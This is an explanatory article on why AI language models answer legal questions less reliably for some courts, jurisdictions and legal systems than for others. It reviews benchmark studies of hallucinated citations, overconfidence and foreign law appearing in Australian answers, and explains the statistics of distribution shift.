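# Uneven reliability of AI language models across courts, jurisdictions and legal systems

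## Courts, legal systems and distribution shift

Language models answer questions about some bodies of law more accurately than others. Researchers have found weaker results on lower courts, on cases that other courts seldom cite, and on some smaller jurisdictions and civil-law systems. They disagree about how much of each gap comes from the law and how much from the language or the design of the test. This matters because lawyers, officials and people without a lawyer ask these models about one particular court, while published scores usually come from a different court or a mixture of many. Judging whether a score applies to the court in question takes some knowledge of how courts differ and a little statistics.

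### Jurisdictions, court levels and precedent

A jurisdiction is a territory or court system with its own binding law. Germany is a jurisdiction, as is California, which has its own statutes and courts within the United States. Courts within a jurisdiction form a hierarchy, and a court's place in it is its court level. Courts of first instance hear the evidence and decide the case, appeal courts review those decisions, and the highest court's rulings are final. In the US federal system, these are the district courts, the 13 courts of appeals and the Supreme Court.

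In a common-law system, such as England, Australia or most of the United States, earlier court decisions can bind later ones, depending on court level and territory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), a published decision of a federal court of appeals binds every federal trial court in its circuit, the region that it serves. It also generally binds later three-judge panels of the same appeal court, until the Supreme Court, a larger panel of that court or Congress changes the rule. It does not bind the other circuits, so each circuit counts as a jurisdiction in its own right. For example, a federal trial judge in Oregon must follow the Ninth Circuit and one in Maine must follow the First, even where the two appeal courts read the same statute in opposite ways.

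When federal appeals courts disagree about what federal law requires, lawyers call it a circuit split. The Congressional Research Service lists 97 appeal decisions from 2025 that opened or widened a split and still stood in July 2026, 28 of them in criminal law and procedure. On each of those points, the right answer depends on the circuit. The Supreme Court can settle a split, but it decided only 68 argued cases in its 2024 term, out of 3,856 filed.

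A civil-law system, such as Germany's, France's, Taiwan's or China's, rests mainly on codes and statutes. Article 10 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) requires disputes to be resolved by law and, where the law has no provision, by custom; it does not list earlier court decisions. The court hierarchy can also differ. Germany has seven federal courts, and *The German Federal Courts Dataset 1950–2019* explains that each takes cases from lower state courts in one area, such as labour or tax law. Civil-law and common-law systems still overlap, since civil-law judges pay attention to higher courts' decisions and common-law jurisdictions have many statutes, including the Californian one in the example below.

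### Where most disputes end

Most disputes never reach a court that sets precedent. *State Courts Play a Key Role in American Life* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) estimates from 2022 data that US state courts handle about 66 million cases a year. Traffic matters made up 57%, disputes over money or property (such as debts and evictions) 20%, criminal matters and protection orders 17%, and family cases 6%. These figures are rough because no state reported complete data, and another method of filling the gaps gave a total of 72 million.

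The pattern is similar elsewhere. In England and Wales, *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) records 1,938,000 County Court claims in 2025 and only 54,000 trials. The court issued 1.2 million judgments that year, but 93% were default judgments. Claimants typically obtain these because the defendant has not responded, and they contain no legal reasoning. For Germany, CEPEJ's *Study on the judicial systems in the EU Member States* (2024), a Council of Europe survey, gives 1.27 new contested civil and commercial cases per 100 inhabitants at first instance in 2023, about fourteen times the 0.09 at second instance.

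Where a lower court does give reasons, the public often cannot read them. The National Archives' *Courts and coverage* says that the official case-law service for England and Wales does not routinely receive judgments from the Crown Court, the County Court or the magistrates' courts, and that judgments given orally may never reach it. New Jersey Courts posts only some unpublished trial court decisions, often at the request of the judge or a party, and tells readers that these set no precedent and should not be cited. For Germany, *Practicing Open Data* (Reitmaier, 2015) cites an old figure, from a 1993 study that put the share of published decisions at 0.5% across all German courts. Reitmaier expected that the situation had improved since then.

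Even appeal courts leave a limited record. U.S. Courts (2025) counted 24,318 federal appeal decisions on the merits in the year to September 2025 and classed 85.9% of them as unpublished, ranging from 61.9% in the First Circuit to 92.2% in the Ninth. Unpublished decisions do not bind later courts and typically give abbreviated reasons, as *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (2022) notes, but despite the name, many are available online and lawyers may cite them. However, *Missing Decisions* (2021) found that in most circuits at least a quarter of merits decisions never reached Westlaw or Lexis, the main commercial databases.

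The written record of the law thus covers higher courts more fully than lower ones, where most people's legal problems are dealt with. A model may still answer lower-court questions correctly, because a County Court judge hearing a debt claim applies the same contract law that the Court of Appeal has explained at length. The record mostly lacks practical details, such as local procedure, the usual size of an award, or how judges in a particular court use their discretion.

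### How a language model learns law

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a function from text to text. Given a prompt, the model produces a likely continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns which continuations are likely from a training corpus, which for the largest models approaches the size of the internet. Developers then train the model further to answer questions helpfully, and many products add retrieval, fetching legal texts from a database and giving them to the model before it answers.

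A language model trained to predict text can learn that a passage is binding in Oregon but not in Maine only from the surrounding words, which don't always include this information. It also learns a rule more easily when thousands of documents repeat it than when only a handful contain it.

Researchers measure what a model has learned with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. The score is an average over the questions the benchmark's builders chose, so it is only indirect evidence of how the model performs on other questions.

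A legal hallucination is a false statement of law or a made-up authority that a model presents as fact. Dahl and colleagues distinguish it from two related faults. A model may contradict its prompt, for example by misdescribing a judgment the user has pasted in, or it may depart from its training corpus, which a lawyer looking for a creative argument might even welcome. Dahl and colleagues consider misstating the law worse than either, because lawyers in common-law systems have to work from binding decisions. But the same statement, such as "A minor may cancel the contract", can be true in one jurisdiction and false in another.

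### Three ways for the data to shift

Write x for an input, meaning the question together with everything the user supplies, and y for the correct answer. Any collection of legal questions has a joint distribution p(x, y), and it factors into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The difference can be in p(x), how often each question arises, or in p(y | x), which answer is correct for a given question.

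Sometimes the questions put to a model change but the rules for answering them don't, which statisticians call covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The legal counterpart is a model that does well on tidy exam questions about leases and then receives a rambling message from a tenant about a broken boiler, to which the same law applies.

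The mix of known groups can also change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) expresses this as a change of weights, from α₁p₁(x, y) + α₂p₂(x, y) + … to β₁p₁(x, y) + β₂p₂(x, y) + …, where each pᵢ is the distribution within one group. In an invented example, a model answers 90% of questions about appeal cases correctly and 60% of those about first-instance cases. It scores 84% on a test in which 80% of the questions concern appeal cases. In an advice office where 90% of the questions concern first-instance cases, the same model is right 63% of the time, although neither the model nor the law has changed. A reader can calculate this local accuracy from the score for each group and the local mix, but not from the overall score alone.

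Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the same input now has a different correct answer. Reweighting old results cannot correct for this, because the old answers are wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that any remedy must include a later learning phase in which the model receives information about the change, possibly as new labelled examples. For a language model, including the text of the new rule in the prompt may serve the same purpose.

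Which of these labels fits a difference between jurisdictions depends on what goes into x. Split the input into the facts f and the jurisdiction j. If the question includes both, the correct answer p(y | f, j) is the same wherever anybody asks it: German law on these facts is German law, whether the user types from Hamburg or Sacramento. Moving the model from California to Germany then changes only the mix of groups. Now leave j out. What remains is an average over jurisdictions:

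p(y | f) = Σⱼ p(j | f) · p(y | f, j)

The weights p(j | f) are the shares of each jurisdiction among questions with those facts. In a place where these shares are different, p(y | f) changes even if no jurisdiction has changed its law. Differences in law between jurisdictions therefore become concept shift when the jurisdiction is left out.

The date belongs in x for the same reason. Under China's earlier civil law, reproduced in China Daily's *General Principles of the Civil Law of the People's Republic of China* (2016), children gained a limited capacity to make contracts at ten. The replacement, reproduced in China Daily's *General Provisions of the Civil Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), lowered the age to eight, and the 2020 code kept it there. The correct answer to a question about a nine-year-old's purchase therefore changed within one country and one language.

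Real cases never repeat exactly, so comparing p(y | x) at the same x is somewhat idealised. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gives a more general definition that pairs inputs from the two settings by optimal transport (a way of matching two distributions with the smallest total distance between pairs) and compares the answers across the pairs. A simpler method in law is to write one set of facts and change only the jurisdiction.

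### One contract under three laws

*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering China, California and Germany, gives the case of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. Here we assume that she did not ask her parents.

Under the Chinese code she has limited capacity. Article 145 makes her contract valid at once if it is purely beneficial to her or suits her age and intelligence, and otherwise only if her legal representative, normally a parent, consents to or ratifies it. A cheap monthly membership might well be valid without consent, but an expensive one might not. At her age, however, she could have full capacity under Article 18, which grants it to minors of 16 or over who live mainly on their own earnings. If she has left school and supports herself, the contract binds her as it would an adult.

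California, by contrast, allows a minor to contract in the same manner as an adult, subject to a power to disaffirm (cancel) the contract, under section 6700 in FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*. Under section 6710 in the same text, the minor may use that power before coming of age or within a reasonable time afterwards. Section 6712 makes an exception for certain contracts for things necessary to support the minor or the minor's family, but it is unlikely to cover an online membership.

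Under sections 107 and 108 of the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, the minor's contract takes effect only if her legal representative approves it. Section 110, the "pocket money" rule, makes an exception for a contract that she performs with money her parents gave her for that purpose or to spend freely. Familienportal NRW's *Pocket money*, a regional government guide, says that the rule does not cover purchases tied to a fixed term, such as a magazine subscription, which stay invalid until the parents approve. EVZ's *Contracts with minors*, from a consumer advice centre, includes a template letter for parents who want to contest a child's internet subscription. The answer would be less clear for a membership that she had already paid for in full from her allowance.

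Now suppose the seller writes to the parents asking them to approve, and they never reply. In Germany, their silence counts as refusal after two weeks. In China, it counts as refusal after 30 days if the contract needed ratification. In California, the letter has no effect, because the power to cancel belongs to the girl and the contract stands until she uses it.

The Chinese and German rules are similar, so a model that confused them would often reach the right general result with the wrong deadline, or miss the Chinese exception for purchases that suit the child's age. Such errors are hard to spot, and they are a reason not to treat "civil law" as a single group when interpreting a model's score.

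To connect the example to the formula, suppose that nine in ten training texts about such purchases concern California and the rest Germany, and that a user describes the facts without naming a place. A model that always gives the likelier answer, "she may cancel", is right nine times in ten on the training mix but never for users in Cologne. Better knowledge of German law would not help much, because the question does not reveal that German law applies. The model would have to ask for the location or answer separately for each place. If the user does name Germany and still receives the Californian rule, the model is at fault. This is a wrong-jurisdiction error, an answer that states a real rule from a jurisdiction other than the one in the question.

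The girl's parents in Cologne would therefore learn little from a high score on Californian contract questions, and they might learn less than it seems from a high score on German law as it stood before a change in the code. They need to know whether they can rely on this model for this task, in this court, under today's law.

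## Lower courts, states and little-cited cases in the United States

The belief that language models are less accurate about lower courts than higher ones is based largely on a test of American case law that Dahl and colleagues published in 2024. Its error rates are still cited, although it tested four models from 2023 that their developers have since replaced. Its finding about court level is also weaker than it first appears.

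### The 2024 test of federal case law

Dahl and colleagues sampled 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of the federal courts. To keep busy years and large states from dominating, they sampled separately by year for the Supreme Court, by circuit and year for the appeal courts, and by state and year for the district courts. Every case came from the printed law reports, so the sample omits the unpublished decisions that make up most of the appeal courts' output.

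Some of the 14 tasks required details from the top of the report: whether the case exists, which court decided it, who wrote the opinion, and its citation (the volume and page of the report). Others required some knowledge of the text, such as whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, a quotation from the opinion, an earlier case it cites, or the year the Supreme Court overruled the case. The hardest tasks required the model to judge whether two cases agree, or to state a case's facts, procedural posture (how it reached the court), later history, core legal question or central holding.

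The researchers had reference answers from legal databases for nine of these tasks but not for the last five. For those five, they asked the model each question twice, with some randomness in its output, and used GPT-4 to check whether the two answers contradicted each other. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but this method misses mistakes that the model repeats, so these error rates are minimums. They also come from only 100 cases at each court level. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later checked 300 of the generated holdings by hand and confirmed only 42 as free of hallucination.

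The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 without retrieval. They ran more than 800,000 queries, some with three worked examples in the prompt and some with none. On the tasks with reference answers, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, with the other two in between.

With those tasks pooled, every model made the fewest errors on the Supreme Court and the most on the district courts. Among the appeal courts, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit (which includes California), the Second (New York), the Third (Pennsylvania and Delaware) and the First (Maine and its neighbours), and tended to do worst on circuits in the middle of the country. The exception was the D.C. Circuit, which had the worst result even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential appeal court. Dahl and colleagues call this counterintuitive but do not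 explain it.

The circuit ranking may partly reflect the models' default answers. A model that answers "Ninth Circuit" by default will name the right court for every Ninth Circuit case, even when it has no information about the case. Dahl and colleagues found that the models named the best-known courts and judges too often. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, for example, Llama 2 favoured Justice Story and PaLM 2 favoured Justice McLean.

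Within the Supreme Court sample, the models made errors less often on prominent cases. Prominence was measured by PageRank, a score based on how many later cases cite a decision and how prominent those cases are. For three of the four models, the improvement was concentrated in roughly the top tenth of cases. The models did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice, and worst on the oldest and newest decisions.

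All four models were overconfident. The researchers sampled ten further answers to each question and took the share that matched the model's main answer as its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 (the most accurate model) and 42 for Llama 2. When a question mentioned a dissent that the named judge never wrote, GPT-4 accepted the false premise 69% of the time for Supreme Court cases and 84% of the time for appeal cases.

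### Court level or obscurity?

The pooled result by court level combines tasks with very different results. The table gives GPT-4's error rates on the 11 tasks that Dahl and colleagues tested at all three court levels. The first six rows come from prompts with worked examples, and the last five are the minimums described above.

| Task | Supreme Court | Appeal courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
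| Whether the case exists | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Author of the opinion | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Quotation | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| A case that it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| Facts | 46% | 75% | 71% |
| Procedural posture | 47% | 66% | 73% |
| Later history | 8% | 45% | 48% |
| Core legal question | 57% | 81% | 76% |
| Central holding | 60% | 83% | 77% |

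The steepest rise is in the second row, and much of it comes from the form of the question. The citation in the prompt shows which series of reports the case appeared in and therefore its court level. That leaves one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeal case and 94 for a district case. Random guessing among those courts would be wrong 0%, 92% and 99% of the time, respectively. GPT-4 did better than that at both lower levels, but its scores on this task cannot be compared directly across levels because the questions are not equally hard.

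The task of naming the court has a large effect on the average. Over the first six tasks, GPT-4's mean error rate is 56% for the Supreme Court, 61% for the appeal courts and 62% for the district courts. Without that task, the means are 67%, 63% and 58%, so the order reverses.

That reversal is also misleading, because Dahl and colleagues counted abstentions, in which a model declines to answer because it does not know, as correct. GPT-4 declined 18% of the citation questions about Supreme Court cases, 53% of those about appeal cases and 73% of those about district cases. When it did give a citation, it was wrong 84%, 99% and almost 100% of the time, respectively. In the quotation task, nearly every quotation GPT-4 offered was wrong at all three levels, so the differences in the table come from how often it declined.

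Excluding abstentions and the court-naming task, GPT-4's mean error rates are 73% for Supreme Court cases, 81% for appeal cases and 78% for district cases. On the five minimum-rate tasks at the bottom of the table, the means are 44%, 70% and 69%. GPT-4 was therefore more reliable on Supreme Court cases than on lower-court cases, but the results give little reason to think it was more reliable on appeal cases than on district cases. On the tasks with reference answers, the other three models also did worse below the Supreme Court, with almost no difference between appeal and district cases. On the minimum-rate tasks, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 did about equally badly at every level, and GPT-3.5 did slightly better on district cases than on Supreme Court cases.

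The existence task is a poor measure of knowledge at any court level, because every case in it was real and a model could score perfectly by always answering "yes". When the researchers tested invented cases, GPT-3.5 accepted 66% of the fake Supreme Court cases and 97% of the fake district court cases as real.

Even the gap between the Supreme Court and lower courts may not be an effect of rank, because Supreme Court decisions also appear in far more texts than district court rulings, which makes them easier to learn. Dahl and colleagues measured prominence only within the Supreme Court, where rank is constant, and found a strong effect. This fits the idea that models make more errors on lower court cases because most of those cases are obscure. A proper test would compare cases from different court levels that later courts had cited equally often. If obscurity is the cause, models should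 be more reliable on a famous district court ruling than on a forgotten Supreme Court one, and it would be a mistake to treat court level itself as a measure of reliability. European tests have found court-level effects in both directions, which is another reason for caution.

### Why rarely mentioned facts go wrong

One explanation comes from the Good–Turing estimate in statistics, which puts the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind at roughly the share of observations whose kind has appeared only once. If a birdwatcher logs 1,000 sightings, and 200 are of species that appear in the log only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 200 in 1,000, or one in five.

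*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applied this to the facts in a model's training data. A model that predicts text well must assign some probability to facts missing from that data, because real text keeps introducing new ones. But the model cannot distinguish these facts from the far more numerous false statements that are also missing, so when it produces a statement that isn't in the data, that statement is almost certainly false.

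Suppose that a model learns from n documents. Let M be the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by n. Let C be the model's miscalibration, which measures how far the probabilities it gives to statements depart from how often those statements occur in real text. The simplest form of Kalai and Vempala's result holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

error rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (number of true facts ÷ number of plausible false ones) − 7/√n

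In an invented example, a model learns from a million documents, each of which gives the name, citation and judge of one case. Of these cases, 200,000 appear only once, so M is 0.2. There are 100,000 plausible false combinations for every true one, which makes the third term 0.003, and the last term is 0.007. If the miscalibration is 0.05, the error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.003 − 0.007 = 0.14. At least 14% of the case details that the model generates will be false, even though its training data contained no errors. If the documents instead concern a more famous court, and only 10,000 of its cases appear only once, M falls to 0.01, the right-hand side becomes negative, and the result no longer implies any errors.

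The proof assumes that documents are drawn independently from an unchanging world, that each contains at most one fact, and that all the facts are true. It also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt, whereas a lawyer asks about a particular case, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. Most importantly, it assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that the model cannot work them out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year in which *The Shining* came out. In law, the name of a judge or the page on which a report begins is arbitrary. Whether a tenant who has paid no rent for six months is in breach of the lease is mostly not arbitrary, because a model that has learned the general rule can apply it to a case it has never seen.

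Experiments support the general relationship but not a precise formula. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the strength of each factor varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. Putting a district court's real numbers into the inequality would therefore not predict a model's error rate for that court.

The theory also fits reported cases less well than it might seem to. Kalai and Vempala argue that it gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once in the training data, which they expect to include most references to books and articles. A reported case is similar, since several databases usually carry it and later judgments may cite it. Where models still get such cases wrong, Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as a limited capacity to store details. But developers try to remove duplicates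 from training data, so ten copies of a little-cited judgment might end up as one. *Place Matters* (2025), a comparison of legal answers across places, offers a looser version of the theory, in which a model may make fewer errors about a law the more legal texts, law firm websites and blog posts mention it. That version also covers facts that appear three or thirty times.

Kalai and Vempala allow that a language model can avoid hallucinating, despite the title of their paper. Their analysis counts an empty answer as true, so a system that always declined would make no errors. It would be badly miscalibrated, because ordinary text seldom admits ignorance, and the large value of C would cancel out the bound. Later training can make a model decline more often, though its calibration suffers somewhat. GPT-4's citation results suggest that this had happened to some extent, since it declined most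 often on district cases, where its answers were almost always wrong. Yet it declined only about one in a thousand questions about who wrote a district court opinion, and got 92% of them wrong.

### What newer models have changed

A search of recent preprints found no repeat of the court-level comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist elsewhere. Recent papers still quote the old rates. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) compares a rate of at least 58% for general models with 17% to 33% for legal research products that use retrieval. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) quotes the range of 58% to 88% but adds that models have since improved "by leaps and bounds". Both statements may describe earlier models fairly, but neither gives a rate for a current model.

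The closest newer evidence concerns made-up citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 of the resulting case citations and counted one as false if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, a statistically significant increase over the best GPT-4o version. Newer models were therefore not steadily better at this task, at least up to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced.

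These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher rates of 2024, because the tests measure different things. Dahl and colleagues asked about cases chosen at random, while Liu and colleagues let the model choose which cases to cite, so it could keep to cases it can cite accurately. The older models seem to have done this, since courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the GPT-4o model with the widest range. A model can therefore make up few citations and still be unreliable on cases it never cites. Liu and colleagues also did not measure in this experiment how often models cited real cases for points those cases do not support.

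Neither study shows whether a current model can describe an obscure ruling from the federal court in Wyoming. The 2024 error rates are probably too high for today's models, but it is unknown how much models have improved, or whether they have improved as much on little-cited cases as on famous ones.

### Differences between states

Dahl and colleagues broke down their district court results by state. Models did particularly well on cases from New York, as one might expect, but also on those from Hawaii and Idaho. Hawaii and Idaho each have only one federal district court, so a model that recognises the state can name the court without knowing anything else. New York has four, yet models still did well there. These results cover only federal courts, so they do not measure knowledge of state law, which governs most evictions, divorces and debts.

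*AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) introduces LaborBench, a benchmark on state statutes built from a US Department of Labor survey. The survey compares unemployment insurance laws across the states, and government lawyers spend about six months on each edition. Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition into questions such as whether a given state defines "employer" differently from the federal statute. They tested five models from 2024 on the yes/no questions: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3.

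Three of the models also answered without retrieval, and they were right only 51% to 56% of the time, little better than chance. When retrieval supplied the statutes and regulations, average accuracy rose to 66%. The results by state use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of the true "yes" answers that it finds. F1 ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi without retrieval, and from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas with it.

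Large states did not always have high scores, and these results do not show that scores simply rise with a state's fame. Retrieval tended to help smaller states more. Scores rose by only 0.05 for California but by 0.30 for Idaho, and the correlation between population and gain across the states was −0.40. This would make sense if models had already learned more about larger states in training. However, Hariri and Ho also compared the gains with 2,970 other measures of state policy and institutions, and found no statistically significant relationships after correcting for the number of comparisons.

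F1 rewards a tendency to answer "yes" where "yes" is often correct. A program that always answered "yes" would score 0.52 in a state where 35% of the correct answers were "yes" and 0.81 in a state where 68% were, which is the whole range between Virginia and Arkansas. The models with retrieval did lean towards "yes". They found about 81% of the true cases, but only 57% of their "yes" answers were right. Some of the difference between states may therefore come from the mix of answers, and measuring how much would require accuracy and the share of "yes" answers for each state.

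LaborBench's answer key also had gaps. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested a specialised statutory search tool on LaborBench and examined 181 cases in which the tool had apparently found a law that did not exist. In 135 of them, the tool was right and the government lawyers had missed the provision. Correcting the key raised the tool's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The check found no omissions for Arizona or Kentucky but nine for Michigan, out of 31 questions on that state, so a system that read Michigan's statutes perfectly would have scored at most 71% under the original key. The 2025 state scores therefore reflect errors by the lawyers as well as the models, and are not a sound basis for deciding that a model is safe in one state and unsafe in another.

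More recent models still have trouble recalling state rules. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on income limits for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. These limits are arbitrary in Kalai and Vempala's sense, since nobody can deduce Oklahoma's from Iowa's. Feng asked for three limits in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, twice each, with no way to look anything up and with little or no reasoning before the answer. The results depended heavily on which limit the question concerned:

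| Income limit | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy coverage | 59% correct | 57% correct |
| Infants under one | 48% correct | 68% correct |
| Parents and caretakers | 21% correct | 28% correct |

The parents' limit was the hardest partly because some states set it in dollars, so its value as a percentage of the federal poverty level changes every year. In about a quarter of the 51 jurisdictions, each model consistently gave an earlier year's correct figure for the same state. Other wrong answers matched the current figure for a different state.

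Feng gives totals for all 51 jurisdictions but no score for each one. With three questions per state, such a score would mean little, because a model that got two of Wyoming's three limits right might be generally good at Wyoming law or might have been lucky. The differences between types of coverage are more informative. Across the same 51 jurisdictions, the same model was two to three times as accurate on pregnancy coverage as on parents' coverage, so even a reliable average for a state could hide a rule that the model usually gets wrong.

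## Common-law countries outside the United States

Australia, Canada, India and England share the English language and the common-law method with the United States, but each has its own statutes and precedents. If a model does worse on their law than on American law, the language is unlikely to be the reason. However, most of the available tests measure how well a model handles one country's law without giving the same model matching questions about US law, so they can reveal a weakness but not how much of it is due to the country.

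### The Allens benchmark of Australian law

The fullest of these tests comes from the Australian commercial law firm Allens (2024), which put 30 questions to five general-purpose chatbots in February 2024. The questions covered ten practice areas, such as tax, employment and banking, and would normally go to a competent mid-level lawyer specialising in the area. Allens adapted the test from one on English law by Linklaters, its alliance partner, and added questions on points specific to Australia.

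The prompt reproduced in Allens (2025) instructed the model to answer concisely as an experienced Australian lawyer, apply Australian law and cite relevant authority. Each model answered each question three times, in a new session each time, because its answers to the same question sometimes differed markedly. Senior lawyers then marked each answer out of 10, with up to 5 marks for substance, 3 for citations and 2 for clarity. A single fictitious citation reduced the citation mark to zero, but an answer whose citations were all fictitious could still score 7.

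Allens reported these averages for 2024:

| Model | Substance (out of 5) | Overall (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, through Microsoft's Bing Copilot | 2.38 | 5.27 |
| Perplexity | 1.62 | 4.27 |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.73 | 3.99 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.03 | 3.74 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1.86 | 3.64 |

GPT-4 came first with the help of web search, yet 52% of its answers received only 1 or 2 marks for substance. That share can include mostly correct answers, since the marking scheme gives 2 marks to an answer that is "generally accurate but contains a number of errors". Across all five models, 32% of answers cited no case or statute, or cited a fictitious one. GPT-4 gave fictitious citations in four of its 90 answers (4.4%).

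GPT-4's average score ranged from 8.44 for banking to 3.78 for intellectual property. This is weak evidence that it handled Australian banking law better than intellectual property law. The banking questions mostly asked for summaries, which models do better, while the intellectual property questions required applying the law to particular facts. There were also only about three questions per practice area, and nobody checked that the different groups of lawyers marked to the same standard.

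Allens asked the same 30 questions again in April 2025, and 23 senior lawyers marked the answers. Stiel, Chen and Tridgell (2025) announced the results that June in *Breakthroughs and pitfalls*. This time Allens tested OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0, running GPT-4o both with and without web search.

The average substance mark rose from 1.92 to 4.3 out of 5. GPT-4o had a slightly higher overall average than o1, but o1 was more consistent. Even these two averaged above 8 out of 10 on only six of the 30 questions. Most models occasionally gave mostly or completely wrong answers.

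Citations improved much less. GPT-4o had the best average citation score, 1.62 out of 3, compared with 1.37 for GPT-4 the year before. The share of answers with missing or invented authority fell from 32% to 23%. GPT-4o invented a citation only once, but 46% of its answers received just 1 mark for citations because it relied on blog posts and law firm websites or left out section numbers. Allens gives two different citation averages for Gemini 1.5, 0.64 and 1.19, so small differences among the weaker models are not very reliable.

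It is hard to say how much of the rise in substance marks came from better models. No model took the test in both years, and a central team moderated the scores in 2025 but not in 2024. The questions and some sample answers had also been online for a year, although Allens found no answers copied word for word. Having the 2025 markers also mark a few of the 2024 answers would have shown the effect of the new marking.

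Allens calls the benchmark annual, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared. Developers have since replaced all the models tested in the 2025 edition, so its scores describe only past performance.

### Foreign law in Australian answers

Both editions found that answers about Australia were "infected" by the law of larger jurisdictions. In 2024, GPT-4 answered a question about a price index by referring to database rights, which exist in EU law but not in Australia. In 2025, nearly every answer to a question about a gene-editing patent mentioned the "doctrine of equivalents", which according to Allens is part of patent law in places such as the United States and the UK but not Australia. One answer from GPT-4o without web search correctly described the doctrine as not Australian, but then claimed that a Canadian case on the subject had influenced Australian law.

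Other answers contained hallucinations based on foreign material. One model cited *Navitaire Inc v Jetstar Airways*, an Australian case that does not exist. It had apparently altered a real English case, *Navitaire Inc v EasyJet*, by replacing the British budget airline with an Australian one and changing the court to match. Allens attributes the invented case to Gemini 1, whereas Linklaters' *Australia* (2024) attributes it to Claude 2. Llama 2 similarly gave a real House of Lords patent decision a fictitious Australian citation.

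Web search did not reliably prevent the problem. When asked about a contract dispute in Parramatta, New South Wales, Gemini 2.0 relied mostly on a crowd-sourced Canadian legal guide, and its only primary source was an English case from 1962.

In the 2024 answers, Allens saw more influence from UK and EU law than from US law. Allens suggests that the models had learned that Australian lawyers and judges usually treat UK sources as more relevant than American ones. If so, the law of the jurisdiction with the most training text does not always crowd out other law in a model's answers, and Australian users have at least as much reason to watch for English rules as for American ones.

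Allens did not report how many answers contained foreign law, so its examples show what kind of error occurs but not how often. A controlled test can measure the frequency by offering another jurisdiction's rule as a wrong answer, as Yang and colleagues do in CROSSLEX.

Invented cases may be a less typical error in answers to everyday legal questions. *Place Matters* asked three models to name and summarise the relevant law for the same scenarios in different places, including Los Angeles and London. Statutes, regulations and other codified rules made up 88.5% of the laws the models identified, and only 0.5% of responses named a law that did not exist. The other hallucinations were non-existent section numbers or false summaries. A user who checked only that the Act exists would miss these errors. The same facts could also present a different task in each place. Family law questions in Los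 Angeles often led to a single statute, the California Family Code, while in London the models had to choose among several.

### English law

Allens says its results support an earlier suggestion by Linklaters that models may do worse on less common legal systems. The examples of foreign law support it, but the scores do not. According to Linklaters' *UK*, an update on the firm's English law test, Google's Bard was the best model in October 2023, with 4.4 out of 10. GPT-4 scored 5.27 on Australian law four months later. The models, questions and markers all differed, so the scores don't show that Australian law is easier either.

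The English test has 50 questions and divides marks the same way. In its second round, in early 2025, o1 scored 6.4 and Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0. Linklaters still advised against using either model for English legal advice without expert supervision, but thought that with it they could be useful for a first draft or a cross-check.

Exam results give a more favourable picture of how models perform on English law. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LegalScope*, report that 28 models averaged 82.5 out of 100 on UK questions, 74.0 on US questions and 65.7 on Australian ones, but attribute these gaps to the sources and formats of the questions. Their sample UK question is multiple choice and comes from the public examples for the Solicitors Qualifying Examination, the entry exam for solicitors in England and Wales. The Australian questions are excerpts from Victorian Bar material.

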